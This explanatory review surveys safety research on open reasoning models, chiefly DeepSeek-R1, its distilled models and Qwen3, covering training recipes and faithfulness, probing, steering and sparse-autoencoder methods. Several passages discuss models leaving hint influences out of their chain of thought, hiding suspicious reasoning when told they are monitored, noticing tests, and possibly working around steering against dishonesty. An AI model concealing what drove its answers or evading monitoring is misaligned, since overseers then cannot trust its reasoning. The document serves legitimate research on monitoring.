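# How safety research on open reasoning models moved from DeepSeek-R1 to Qwen3, gpt-oss and OLMo 3

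## Background: what researchers need from an open reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. On a hard mathematics problem it can run to thousands of words, as the model tries a method, drops it, starts another and checks the result. Safety researchers value the chain of thought because a bad intention or a hidden influence might show there before it shows in the answer. To test how far the text can be trusted, they need all of it, and often access to the model's internals as well. The makers of closed models seldom provide either.

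DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, gave outsiders both. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits its release with enabling independent safety research on models near the frontier. Other open reasoning models followed within the year, and much of the research moved to them. Which model suits an experiment depends on how its developer built it and how much of that process the developer released.

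### How developers build a reasoning model

Development starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues text but has had no separate training to answer, reason or refuse, though its training data may include examples of answering and reasoning. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe deliberately mixing instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of base training to prepare the model for the training that followed.

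Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. It trains the model to reproduce example responses, in this case long worked solutions, often written by another model. A model trained to imitate the text of another, usually larger, model is called a distilled model. DeepSeek released several alongside R1.

Many recipes then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code with test cases, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt with others at the same question. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model makes 16 attempts at a question, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right and a right answer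 earns 1, each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Apart from a reward for putting the reasoning between the proper tags, the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Long, self-correcting chains of thought still emerged in R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly on the base model, with no SFT first, a procedure researchers now call RL-Zero.

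Preference training targets qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from pairs of responses to favour the chosen one over the rejected one. Developers use preference training at different stages. DeepSeek used reward models instead of DPO, and added preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's final reinforcement-learning stage. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes OLMo 3, ran SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT. Researchers therefore need to know a model's training recipe to work out which stage produced a behaviour.

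### Open weights, full openness and size

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, but its data and training code may remain secret. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on OLMo 3's predecessor, argues that weights are only the final product of a long development process and cannot support many kinds of research by themselves. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss are open-weight models, while OLMo 3 is fully open.

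A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) lists R1 at 671 billion parameters with 37 billion active per token, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 117 billion with 5.1 billion active. The active count determines the amount of arithmetic per token, but a machine still has to hold the whole model in memory. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore be fast but too large for a laboratory's hardware.

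*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides evidence on what downloadable weights add. It reviews about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of eight open model families, and finds 258 (242 after removing duplicates) that used a model in a way that required its weights. It compares these with 137 papers that used closed models, and sorts both groups into eight kinds of use.

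Five of the eight uses of a model are impossible without weights: continued pretraining, compression, combining models, benchmarking hardware, and other modifications. Two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internals, mostly need weights because closed developers offer only a restricted version. For example, OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted a data file of up to 512 megabytes and returned a few loss and accuracy figures. Only prompting needs no weights, and it accounts for nearly all the work in papers on closed models. Among the papers that needed weights, 67% fine-tuned a model and 27% examined a model's internals.

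This is good evidence that access to weights widens the range of methods, but weaker evidence of how often researchers use that range. Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted an open model, so their open sample was selected for work that depends on weights. The sample also ends before R1 and includes no models with open pretraining data, so the study cannot show what full openness adds.

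### Four methods

Faithfulness is how well a model's chain of thought reports what produced its answer. The planted-hint test measures it by introducing a cause that the researcher controls. In Young's version, the model first answers a multiple-choice question unaided and picks B, for example. It then gets the same question with an added line claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the researcher assumes the hint caused the switch, and a judge checks whether the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the model acknowledged the hint.

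These rates depend heavily on the hints used and how the answers are judged. Young found 74.8% for R1, while an earlier test by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, which may account for part of the gap. On the same 10,276 switches, one way of judging gave 69.7% overall and another gave 82.6%. Researchers also disagree about what should count as faithful. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, count only a stated decision to cater to the user's preference, since a chain of thought can mention the preference once and then argue for it throughout without recording such a decision. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues instead that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint at all. Rates from different studies are therefore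 hard to compare. Ranking models within one study is safer, though a change of judge can alter the ranking too.

The other three methods need access to the model's internals. At each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state or activation. A linear probe is a simple classifier that makes a prediction from a weighted sum of those numbers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took chains of thought from R1's distilled models and from QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model by Alibaba's Qwen team, and split them at each intermediate answer. They then trained probes to predict from the hidden state whether each answer was correct. Many of the best probes were linear. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe trained on one distilled model's answers to grade-school math problems scored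 0.82 on problems of that kind but only 0.56 on logic questions.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) includes this limit in its definition of probing. Zhang and colleagues found an example of such unused information. Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy, so the model had kept reasoning after its hidden states already indicated that its answer was right. A failed probe, in turn, doesn't prove that information is absent. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that linear probes did little better than chance at reading the final answer from the middle of a chain of thought in R1 and gpt-oss, while attention probes, which pool information over many tokens, succeeded.

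A steering vector changes the hidden states. The usual recipe, difference of means, averages the activations where a behaviour occurs and subtracts the average over a comparison set:

steering vector = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation in the comparison set

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, built a steering vector for backtracking, which is when a model abandons one approach for another. They generated chains of thought for 500 tasks, had GPT-4o label the sentences, and computed the vector from the labelled passages. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector made R1's distilled models backtrack more and subtracting it made them backtrack less, which is causal evidence that a probe cannot provide.

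Both methods require the researcher to name the behaviour in advance, but a sparse autoencoder does not. As *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes, it is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero on any given token. People then look at the texts on which a feature is active and try to say what it stands for. For example, a feature that is active whenever the model writes "wait" might look like a feature for reconsidering.

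A feature that seems to represent reasoning might also just respond to the word "wait". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took features that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text, and inserted a few of the words that most activated each one into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features. A language model could write non-reasoning text that activated the remaining features, and could paraphrase real reasoning so that they no longer activated. The result bears directly on studies that select features by their response to a reasoning vocabulary, such as *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* by Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues.

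### Properties that decide which experiments are possible

Researchers first need a model small enough for them to run. Most models in the CSET sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and could run on a single graphics processor or a small cluster, but R1 is too large for that. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, announced the first sparse autoencoders trained on R1. Goodfire's release page, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, acknowledges that most independent researchers would struggle to run the model, so the company also published databases of the texts that most strongly activate each feature. Large models also require a lot of storage. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* reports that one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens of Kimi K2 Thinking, another very large open model, take up about 33 terabytes after compression.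 If the only available model is this large, a small laboratory cannot train its own sparse autoencoder.

The planted-hint test requires readable reasoning. Young's keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in roughly 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers that followed, so a researcher who could read only the answers would miss most of them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about that gap. Readable reasoning also lets researchers count verbalised evaluation awareness, meaning statements in the chain of thought that the model may be undergoing a test. Gema and colleagues found such statements in up to 14.1% of one model's transcripts in one condition, and removed them from their main analysis.

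A switch that turns reasoning off lets researchers test how reasoning itself affects a model's behaviour. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one confounds the effect of reasoning with every other difference in their training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares Qwen3 with and without reasoning at two sizes, using the same weights in both modes at each size.

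Researchers also need the base model to find out what reasoning training changed. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the R1 distilled model built on it, and traces hesitation words to about 2.4% of the features that describe the difference between the two. Removing those features shortened the responses, often without harming accuracy. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) examines how much of the mechanisms behind reasoning already existed in the base model. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen3 32B has no released base model, so neither comparison is possible for it.

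To find when a behaviour changed during training, researchers need more than the two endpoints. They need checkpoints that the developer saved and released for every stage. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples about twenty checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of training for each of several models, including OLMo 3 7B, to establish the order in which skills appear. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 42 OLMo 3 checkpoints from across all three stages of base training. The later checkpoints, after SFT, DPO and RLVR, matter more for safety questions, and without them nobody can tell which stage introduced a behaviour.

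Researchers also need a model's pretraining data to check whether the model has seen a test before. Ettinger and colleagues warn that such contamination can make meaningless rewards look as effective as correct ones in reinforcement-learning experiments, because training then draws out answers that the base model had already seen. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* includes OLMo 3 partly because its data allows this check.

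Knowing what the developer rewarded in training matters most to researchers who want to use the chain of thought as evidence. If training penalised alarming reasoning, its absence may reflect only the penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* is fairly specific about its rewards. The helpfulness reward depended only on the final summary, but the safety reward covered the whole response, including the reasoning. A further reward favoured chains of thought that stayed in one language. Without such an account, researchers studying whether pressure on the chain of thought makes it less faithful cannot tell which models faced that pressure.

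Finally, the licence governs what researchers may do with a model after modifying it. Some safety work depends on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a behaviour, such as concealing a goal, so that others can study it. If the licence forbids sharing altered weights, a team cannot lawfully give its model organism to another laboratory, which then cannot replicate the work on the same model.

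### Releases, January to December 2025

- January 2025: DeepSeek-R1, from DeepSeek, with R1-Zero and the distilled models.
- March 2025: Llama Nemotron, from the chipmaker NVIDIA; the largest version followed in April.
- April 2025: Qwen3, from Alibaba.
- April 2025: Phi-4-reasoning, from Microsoft.
- August 2025: gpt-oss, from OpenAI, in two sizes.
- November 2025: OLMo 3 Think, from Ai2, in two sizes.
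- December 2025: OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from Ai2, after a longer run of reinforcement learning.

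## DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models: the first studies, in early 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek released eight models: R1, R1-Zero and six smaller distilled models. R1 and R1-Zero were both trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. R1's performance was close to that of the best closed models at the time. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT licence, which places almost no limits on use, and allowed anyone to train other models on R1's outputs. A laboratory could therefore modify R1 and share the result.

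R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek taught R1 a conversational style before starting its reinforcement learning. DeepSeek kept R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions to thousands of problems and asked human annotators to rewrite the reasoning in that style. A language model then rewrote more solutions to match, and people checked them. After training on these examples, R1 tended to write "I" where R1-Zero had written "we" or avoided the first person. DeepSeek cautioned that the vivid style came mainly from its own design choices and might lead to unwarranted trust. Those choices also matter to researchers who look for signs of intention in R1's chain of thought, because they partly determined how the reasoning was worded.

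### Six models that learned by imitation

DeepSeek built the distilled models on open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and Meta's Llama 3 series. *DeepSeek-R1* lists each distilled model's average score on AIME 2024 and the model it was built on.

| Distilled model | Starting model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% |
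| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% |

DeepSeek fine-tuned each distilled model on about 800,000 examples, going through the set two or three times. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems with worked solutions, and the rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each reasoning problem from the checkpoint at the end of R1's first stage of reinforcement learning. It kept only the solutions with correct answers and removed chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The distilled models therefore imitated the reasoning of an unfinished R1, from before the second stage of reinforcement learning, in which DeepSeek added its rewards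 for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the distilled models. It acknowledged that doing so could improve them substantially, but left that to other researchers because it wanted to show what distillation could do alone. It also trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no distillation. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size.

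This history limits what a study of a distilled model can show. When R1-Distill-Qwen-14B writes "wait" and changes course, it is reproducing a pattern from its training examples, all of which ended in a correct answer. Its training did not reward it for catching mistakes. Researchers can still find out how the network produces the change of course and whether the answer depends on it, but they can't learn from such a model how reinforcement learning produces the habit, or whether training pressure would teach a model to leave things out of its chain of thought.

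### Why researchers chose the small models

The distilled models were much easier to run than R1 itself. According to DeepSeek's model card, Hugging Face's Transformers, a standard software library for running open models, did not yet support R1 directly, whereas the distilled models ran like any other Qwen or Llama model. The card's example command for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model split it across only two graphics processors. Studies that needed only R1's text could use the full model, but academic work on model internals mostly used the distilled ones.

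Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who supervises newcomers to the field, gave similar advice in February 2025. In a call for applications to a research programme, he put reasoning models first in a list of promising topics and called them badly understudied. He thought small distilled models such as the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen were tractable to study and larger ones would be better, but he doubted that anyone needed the full R1.

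He said he would welcome careful experiments even if they used only the text, such as keeping the first lines of a chain of thought, regenerating the rest and checking whether the answer stayed the same. He also asked whether a model working on a hard problem makes steady progress towards the key idea, or whether each line is just another chance to find it. To test whether reading the chain of thought would work as a safety measure, he suggested telling a model that someone was monitoring its reasoning and seeing whether it still misbehaved but stopped writing suspicious thoughts. He proposed studying internals with probes, steering vectors for behaviours such as backtracking, and comparisons of a distilled model with the model it started from. He was less enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders than he had been, but suggested checking whether those trained on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B still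 worked on its distilled version.

Papers on several of these ideas soon followed. Nanda co-authored two of them, the steering study by Venhoff and colleagues and *Thought Anchors*, so their overlap with his list reflects one group's programme more than agreement across the field.

### Planted hints: does R1 report what influenced it?

The first faithfulness test of R1, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), appeared within weeks of the model's release. It compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers: R1 with DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the thinking version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with the standard one. It also tested four ordinary models with no reasoning counterpart. The study gave every model the planted-hint test on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test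 of knowledge.

The hints, which Chua and Evans call cues, made the reasoning models change their answers on roughly 10% to 30% of questions, while chance variation and small changes of wording accounted for changes on 1% to 5%. A judge model then checked whether each response described how the cue changed the answer, and repeating the cue wasn't enough to count.

When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, R1 acknowledged its influence in 59% of switches and DeepSeek-V3 in 7%. The other two reasoning models reached 47% and 68%, and no ordinary model exceeded 13%. But R1's rate depended heavily on the cue:

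| Cue | R1's acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 59% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% |
| A black square marking the answer, as in the worked examples above it | 25% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 6% |
| A user's objection: "Are you sure?" | near 0% |

Chua and Evans suspected that post-training makes some influences more acceptable to mention than others, and that deferring to a professor is easier to admit than giving in to a user who doubts the answer. If so, the test works worst on the influences that most concern safety researchers, because a model that yields to pressure without mentioning it appears to have changed its answer on the merits.

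Chua and Evans also tested whether the reasoning models acknowledged cues more often only because long chains of thought mention everything, including cues that had no effect. They counted how often a model claimed to have followed a cue when it had not switched its answer. The reasoning models still did better than ordinary models on a score that combined these false claims with failures to acknowledge cues that had switched the answer. They also did better than random acknowledgement would, except on the inserted answer and the user's objection. Asking ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning made no significant difference.

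To explain the gap, Chua and Evans looked at how developers train ordinary models. Reward models often score the whole response, including the reasoning, and might penalize a response for admitting that a cue decided the answer. Chua and Evans did not have access to the actual reward models, so they used GPT-4o instead. For each question, they took two responses with the same answer, only one of which acknowledged the cue, and asked GPT-4o to rate how well each followed instructions. Excluding ties, GPT-4o gave the higher rating to the response without the acknowledgement in 63% of pairs from the Gemini reasoning model and 71% of pairs from the Qwen one. A reward based only on correctness would have scored both responses the same. These results make the explanation plausible, but GPT-4o's ratings are only indirect evidence about the rewards used to train any particular model.

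The distilled models complicate that explanation. R1-Distill-Llama-70B acknowledged the professor's influence in 48% of switches, while the Llama model it started from almost never did. Training on R1's text, without any reinforcement learning, was evidently enough to pass on much of this behavior. But the transfer was uneven: the distilled model acknowledged the black square only 9% of the time, compared with 25% for R1, and smaller distilled models tended to acknowledge cues less often. A low faithfulness rate in a small distilled model is therefore weak evidence about R1's own rate.

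In May 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published their own planted-hint study, with its figure of 39% for R1. That is well within the range Chua and Evans found across cues, so the two studies need not conflict, but they encouraged different readings. Chua and Evans stressed the improvement over ordinary models, which they considered promising, but added that reasoning models were still not highly faithful in absolute terms. A safety team that planned to rely on the chain of thought would care more about the absolute rate, and in both studies R1 often left out an influence that had changed its answer.

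### Steering the reasoning of distilled models

Venhoff and colleagues used steering to test whether a behaviour visible in the text corresponds to something simple inside the network. They chose the behaviours by reading 100 chains of thought from R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, but steered only three distilled models: Qwen-1.5B, Llama-8B and Qwen-14B.

They first compared five distilled models with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The distilled models wrote 27.6 sentences per response on average, and the ordinary models wrote 14.4. A larger share of the distilled models' sentences backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested examples, and a smaller share brought in outside knowledge. The comparison does not isolate the effect of distillation, because several of the ordinary models were versions trained to follow instructions, not the models DeepSeek had started from.

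Venhoff and colleagues averaged activations over the first tokens of each labelled passage and the token just before it, to capture the model's turn to the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. To choose where to intervene, they estimated how much adding the vector at each layer would change the model's prediction of the next token, then picked the layer with the largest effect. They ignored the earliest layers, where the vectors mostly reflected particular words. They added the backtracking vector at layer 12 of Llama-8B, layer 17 of Qwen-1.5B and layer 29 of Qwen-14B.

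The results were similar in models of different sizes and from two developers, so the effect is less likely to be specific to one model. The vectors for most behaviours also pointed in different directions, so they were not all versions of a single vector for longer or more hesitant reasoning.

The evidence is limited because the study measured only the share of tokens showing each behaviour, not whether a model that backtracks more solves more problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tasks, and each response was limited to 1,000 tokens. R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, so the study provides little evidence about behaviour late in a long chain of thought. A follow-up in July 2025, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, applied the same method to backtracking and added a cruder measure, the share of words that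 were "wait" or "hmm".

### Which sentences decide the answer?

Answering Nanda's question about dice required an experiment on the course of a single chain of thought. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ran one on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and repeated most of it on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They chose ten competition problems from the MATH dataset that the Qwen model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences, and GPT-4o sorted the sentences into types such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating and expressing uncertainty.

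An older way to measure a sentence's importance was to interrupt the model after it and demand an answer. On this measure calculations mattered most. But the method misses a sentence that sets up a calculation the model has yet to perform, because at the moment of interruption the benefit has not arrived. Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model continue to the end. They generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write something else in its place. From the second set they used only those in which the replacement had a clearly different meaning, since a paraphrase would tell them nothing. The importance of a sentence S is then

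importance(S) = D[ answers when a different sentence replaces S ‖ answers when S stays ]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, and the model reaches the first in 80% of continuations with the sentence but only 30% without it. The importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. If the sentence made no difference to the answers, it would be 0.

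One of the problems asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model started from the fact that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, which suggests 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The model's chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it planned to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing an immediate answer after sentence 13 would have hidden this rise, since the model had not yet done the conversion. It later found that its two answers disagreed, checked its arithmetic and worked out why 20 was wrong.

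Across the 20 chains of thought, a few sentences influenced the final answer far more than the rest. Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked, had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. Calculation was the most common type, at about a third of all sentences, but much of it followed from earlier decisions. The Llama model showed the same pattern.

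Bogdan and colleagues then looked for traces of these sentences inside the network. Attention heads are components that draw information from earlier tokens, and some of them concentrated on a few earlier sentences throughout the rest of the chain. These "receiver heads" tended to focus on sentences containing plans, expressions of uncertainty or checks of previous work. The researchers switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 27.7% when they chose the strongest receiver heads, and to 37.3% when they chose other heads from the same layers. When they switched off 256 heads, the difference between the two choices was only about four points, and with 128, neither choice significantly reduced accuracy. The results show that receiver heads contribute to the reasoning, but the effect was clear only when more than a quarter of the model's heads were disabled.

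A third method blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The results correlated positively with those of the resampling method in 19 of the 20 chains, though the average correlation was only 0.20.

The resampling result is the best supported of the three, because the experiment changes the text and observes the answer directly. But it rests on ten mathematics problems that the model found moderately difficult, and the estimate becomes unreliable when few of the replacement sentences differ in meaning. The evidence about receiver heads is weaker. A sentence's position in the chain affects how much attention it receives, and the Qwen model concentrated its attention more than its base model did, but the Llama model did not. Bogdan and colleagues called the work preliminary. They justified doing it partly by citing faithfulness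 tests, including Chen and colleagues', as a reason to doubt that a chain of thought accurately describes the model's reasoning.

With 144 sentences per chain and 100 continuations from each, applying the method to 20 chains requires nearly 290,000 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long. Few academic groups could have generated that much text with the full R1, which is why the distilled models were so useful.

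### Sparse autoencoders on the full R1

Goodfire, a company with its own software for running very large models, studied the internals of the full R1. It trained two sparse autoencoders on R1's activations, one using a general set of reasoning problems and the other using OpenR1-Math, a large collection of mathematical reasoning. Some of the features corresponded to behaviours such as backtracking. When Goodfire tried to steer R1 by strengthening individual features, it found two effects it had not seen in ordinary models.

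The first was that steering R1 failed until the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…", whereas steering usually works from the first token of a response. More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought began with "Okay,". Goodfire also found that certain tokens near the end of this opening had unusually high activations, a pattern that ordinary models show at the very start of a response. It proposed that such openings were so common in R1's training data that the model processed them as part of the prompt. DeepSeek's account of the training data fits this idea, since two of the three example responses that *DeepSeek-R1* prints in full open their reasoning with "Okay, I need to".

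The second effect appeared when Goodfire strengthened a feature too much. An ordinary model keeps bringing up the feature's subject and then becomes incoherent. With some features, R1 first went back to its original behaviour and became incoherent only when Goodfire raised the strength further. For example, strengthening a feature for answering quickly shortened R1's reasoning about the meaning of life only within a certain range of strengths. Goodfire's working hypothesis was that R1 detects when its internal activity is confused and corrects itself, as it does in its text after a failed attempt.

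If that were right, steering would be less reliable as a safety measure, because a model might, for instance, work around an attempt to suppress dishonesty. But Goodfire gave a few selected examples and said it had not systematically studied how often either effect occurred or why. Other explanations are possible, including some peculiarity of the autoencoders.

### Practical limits

Researchers who could run R1 still had to deal with its tendency to produce endless repetition or incoherent text. To prevent this, DeepSeek recommended a sampling temperature between 0.5 and 0.7; temperature controls how random the output is. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that always choosing the most likely token, which amounts to a temperature of zero, made repetition more common in long outputs. Bogdan and colleagues followed the recommendation, but Chua and Evans used a temperature of zero, and Venhoff and colleagues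 always took the most likely token. These last two choices made the runs easier to reproduce, but they meant testing the models outside the conditions DeepSeek advised.

DeepSeek also advised against system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Many safety tests use them to give a model a role, a goal or a set of rules, so experimenters had to put these in the user's message instead. Showing R1 worked examples before a question consistently lowered its performance, which may have affected the cues in Chua and Evans's study that relied on such examples. R1 also could not use tools such as a search engine or calculator, and it sometimes reasoned too long about simple questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports, from informal observation, that very long contexts, which included R1's own reasoning, could overwhelm the model and make it ignore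 instructions and produce long stretches of incoherent text.

The downloadable R1 also lacked the separate system that DeepSeek's online service used to filter risky requests and answers. In DeepSeek's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, R1 alone gave unsafe responses 85.9% of the time. Adding the filter reduced this to 4.3%, mostly because the combined system refused to answer. Safety tests on the downloaded weights therefore didn't measure the safety of the online service, which most people used.

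DeepSeek removed one of these obstacles in May 2025 by adding support for system prompts in an update, R1-0528. Alibaba had released Qwen3 by then, and DeepSeek used the architecture of Qwen3-8B for the small model it released with the update.

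## Qwen3: many sizes and a reasoning mode that can be switched off

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3 in April 2025, three months after R1. With R1, researchers had to choose between a model too large for most laboratories and small models trained only to imitate its text. Qwen3 came in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and each could answer with or without a chain of thought. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify and redistribute the models.

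The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six dense models and two mixture-of-experts models. It gives their scores with reasoning on and off on AIME 2024, the competition DeepSeek had used to evaluate R1.

| Model | Active parameters | Training after pretraining | AIME 2024, reasoning on | AIME 2024, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | all | distillation | 10.7% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | all | distillation | 48.3% | 13.4% |
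| Qwen3-4B | all | distillation | 73.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | all | distillation | 76.0% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | all | distillation | 79.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | distillation | 80.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | all | four stages | 81.4% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | four stages | 85.7% | 40.1% |

Qwen3-14B came within a point of R1's 79.8% with about a fiftieth of the parameters, and Qwen3-4B did slightly better than R1's 32-billion-parameter distilled model. Small gaps mean little, because the competition has only 30 problems and Qwen ran the comparison itself. Even so, a lab with a single GPU could now study a model that was good at hard mathematics and repeat an experiment at several sizes within one family. The Qwen team had also trained the models to call tools over several turns, which R1 could not do.

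### How Qwen trained the models

The two largest models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, went through four stages of training after pretraining.

The first stage was a short round of SFT on long chains of thought. The Qwen team collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, and dropped those that an older model could solve without reasoning. QwQ-32B wrote solutions to the rest. The team discarded solutions with wrong answers, heavy repetition or apparent guesswork, and those whose final summary did not match the reasoning. It kept this stage small to teach the basic patterns of reasoning and leave most of the improvement to reinforcement learning.

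The second stage was reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, using the same algorithm as DeepSeek. Over 170 steps, the largest model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.

The third stage, which Qwen calls thinking mode fusion, was another round of SFT that taught this reasoning model to answer without reasoning as well. It used a mixture of examples with and without a chain of thought. The second-stage model generated the examples with reasoning, so that the new training would not undo what it had learned. The examples without reasoning covered a wider range of tasks, including translation, creative writing and role-play.

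The fourth stage applied reinforcement learning to more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and using tools. Some rewards came from fixed rules and others from models that scored the response, but the technical report does not specify whether those models also scored the reasoning. The last two stages made Qwen3-32B better at following instructions but slightly worse at hard mathematics, with its AIME 2024 score falling from 83.8% to 81.4%. The Qwen team accepted this loss to make the model more versatile.

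The six smaller models learned from the two largest, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B. Each first trained on text that the larger models had written in both modes. It then wrote its own responses, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards those of one of the larger models by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. R1's distilled models had only the first kind of training. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the second kind reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint reached 67.6% after 17,920.

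### How the switch works

Qwen3 normally writes its chain of thought between an opening and a closing tag. In the training examples without reasoning, the Qwen team kept both tags but left nothing between them, so the model learned to answer directly after an empty block. A developer can turn reasoning off by placing an empty block at the start of the model's response, and a setting in the standard software does this automatically.

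Users can also switch modes by adding a short flag to a message, but this works only if the model obeys the flag. On Qwen's own test, which scattered flags through long conversations, Qwen3-32B scored 88.7% after the third training stage and 98.9% after the fourth. Inserting the empty block is therefore safer for experiments.

Researchers can also interrupt the chain of thought at a chosen length, insert a statement that time is short, and let the model answer from what it has written so far. The Qwen team did not train for this ability, but reports that it appeared once the models had learned both modes.

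DeepSeek-R1 has no switch for turning reasoning off, so Chua and Evans had to compare it with DeepSeek-V3. With Qwen3, a researcher can load one set of weights and ask each question twice, with and without the empty thinking block. Any consistent difference between the answers then comes from the mode.

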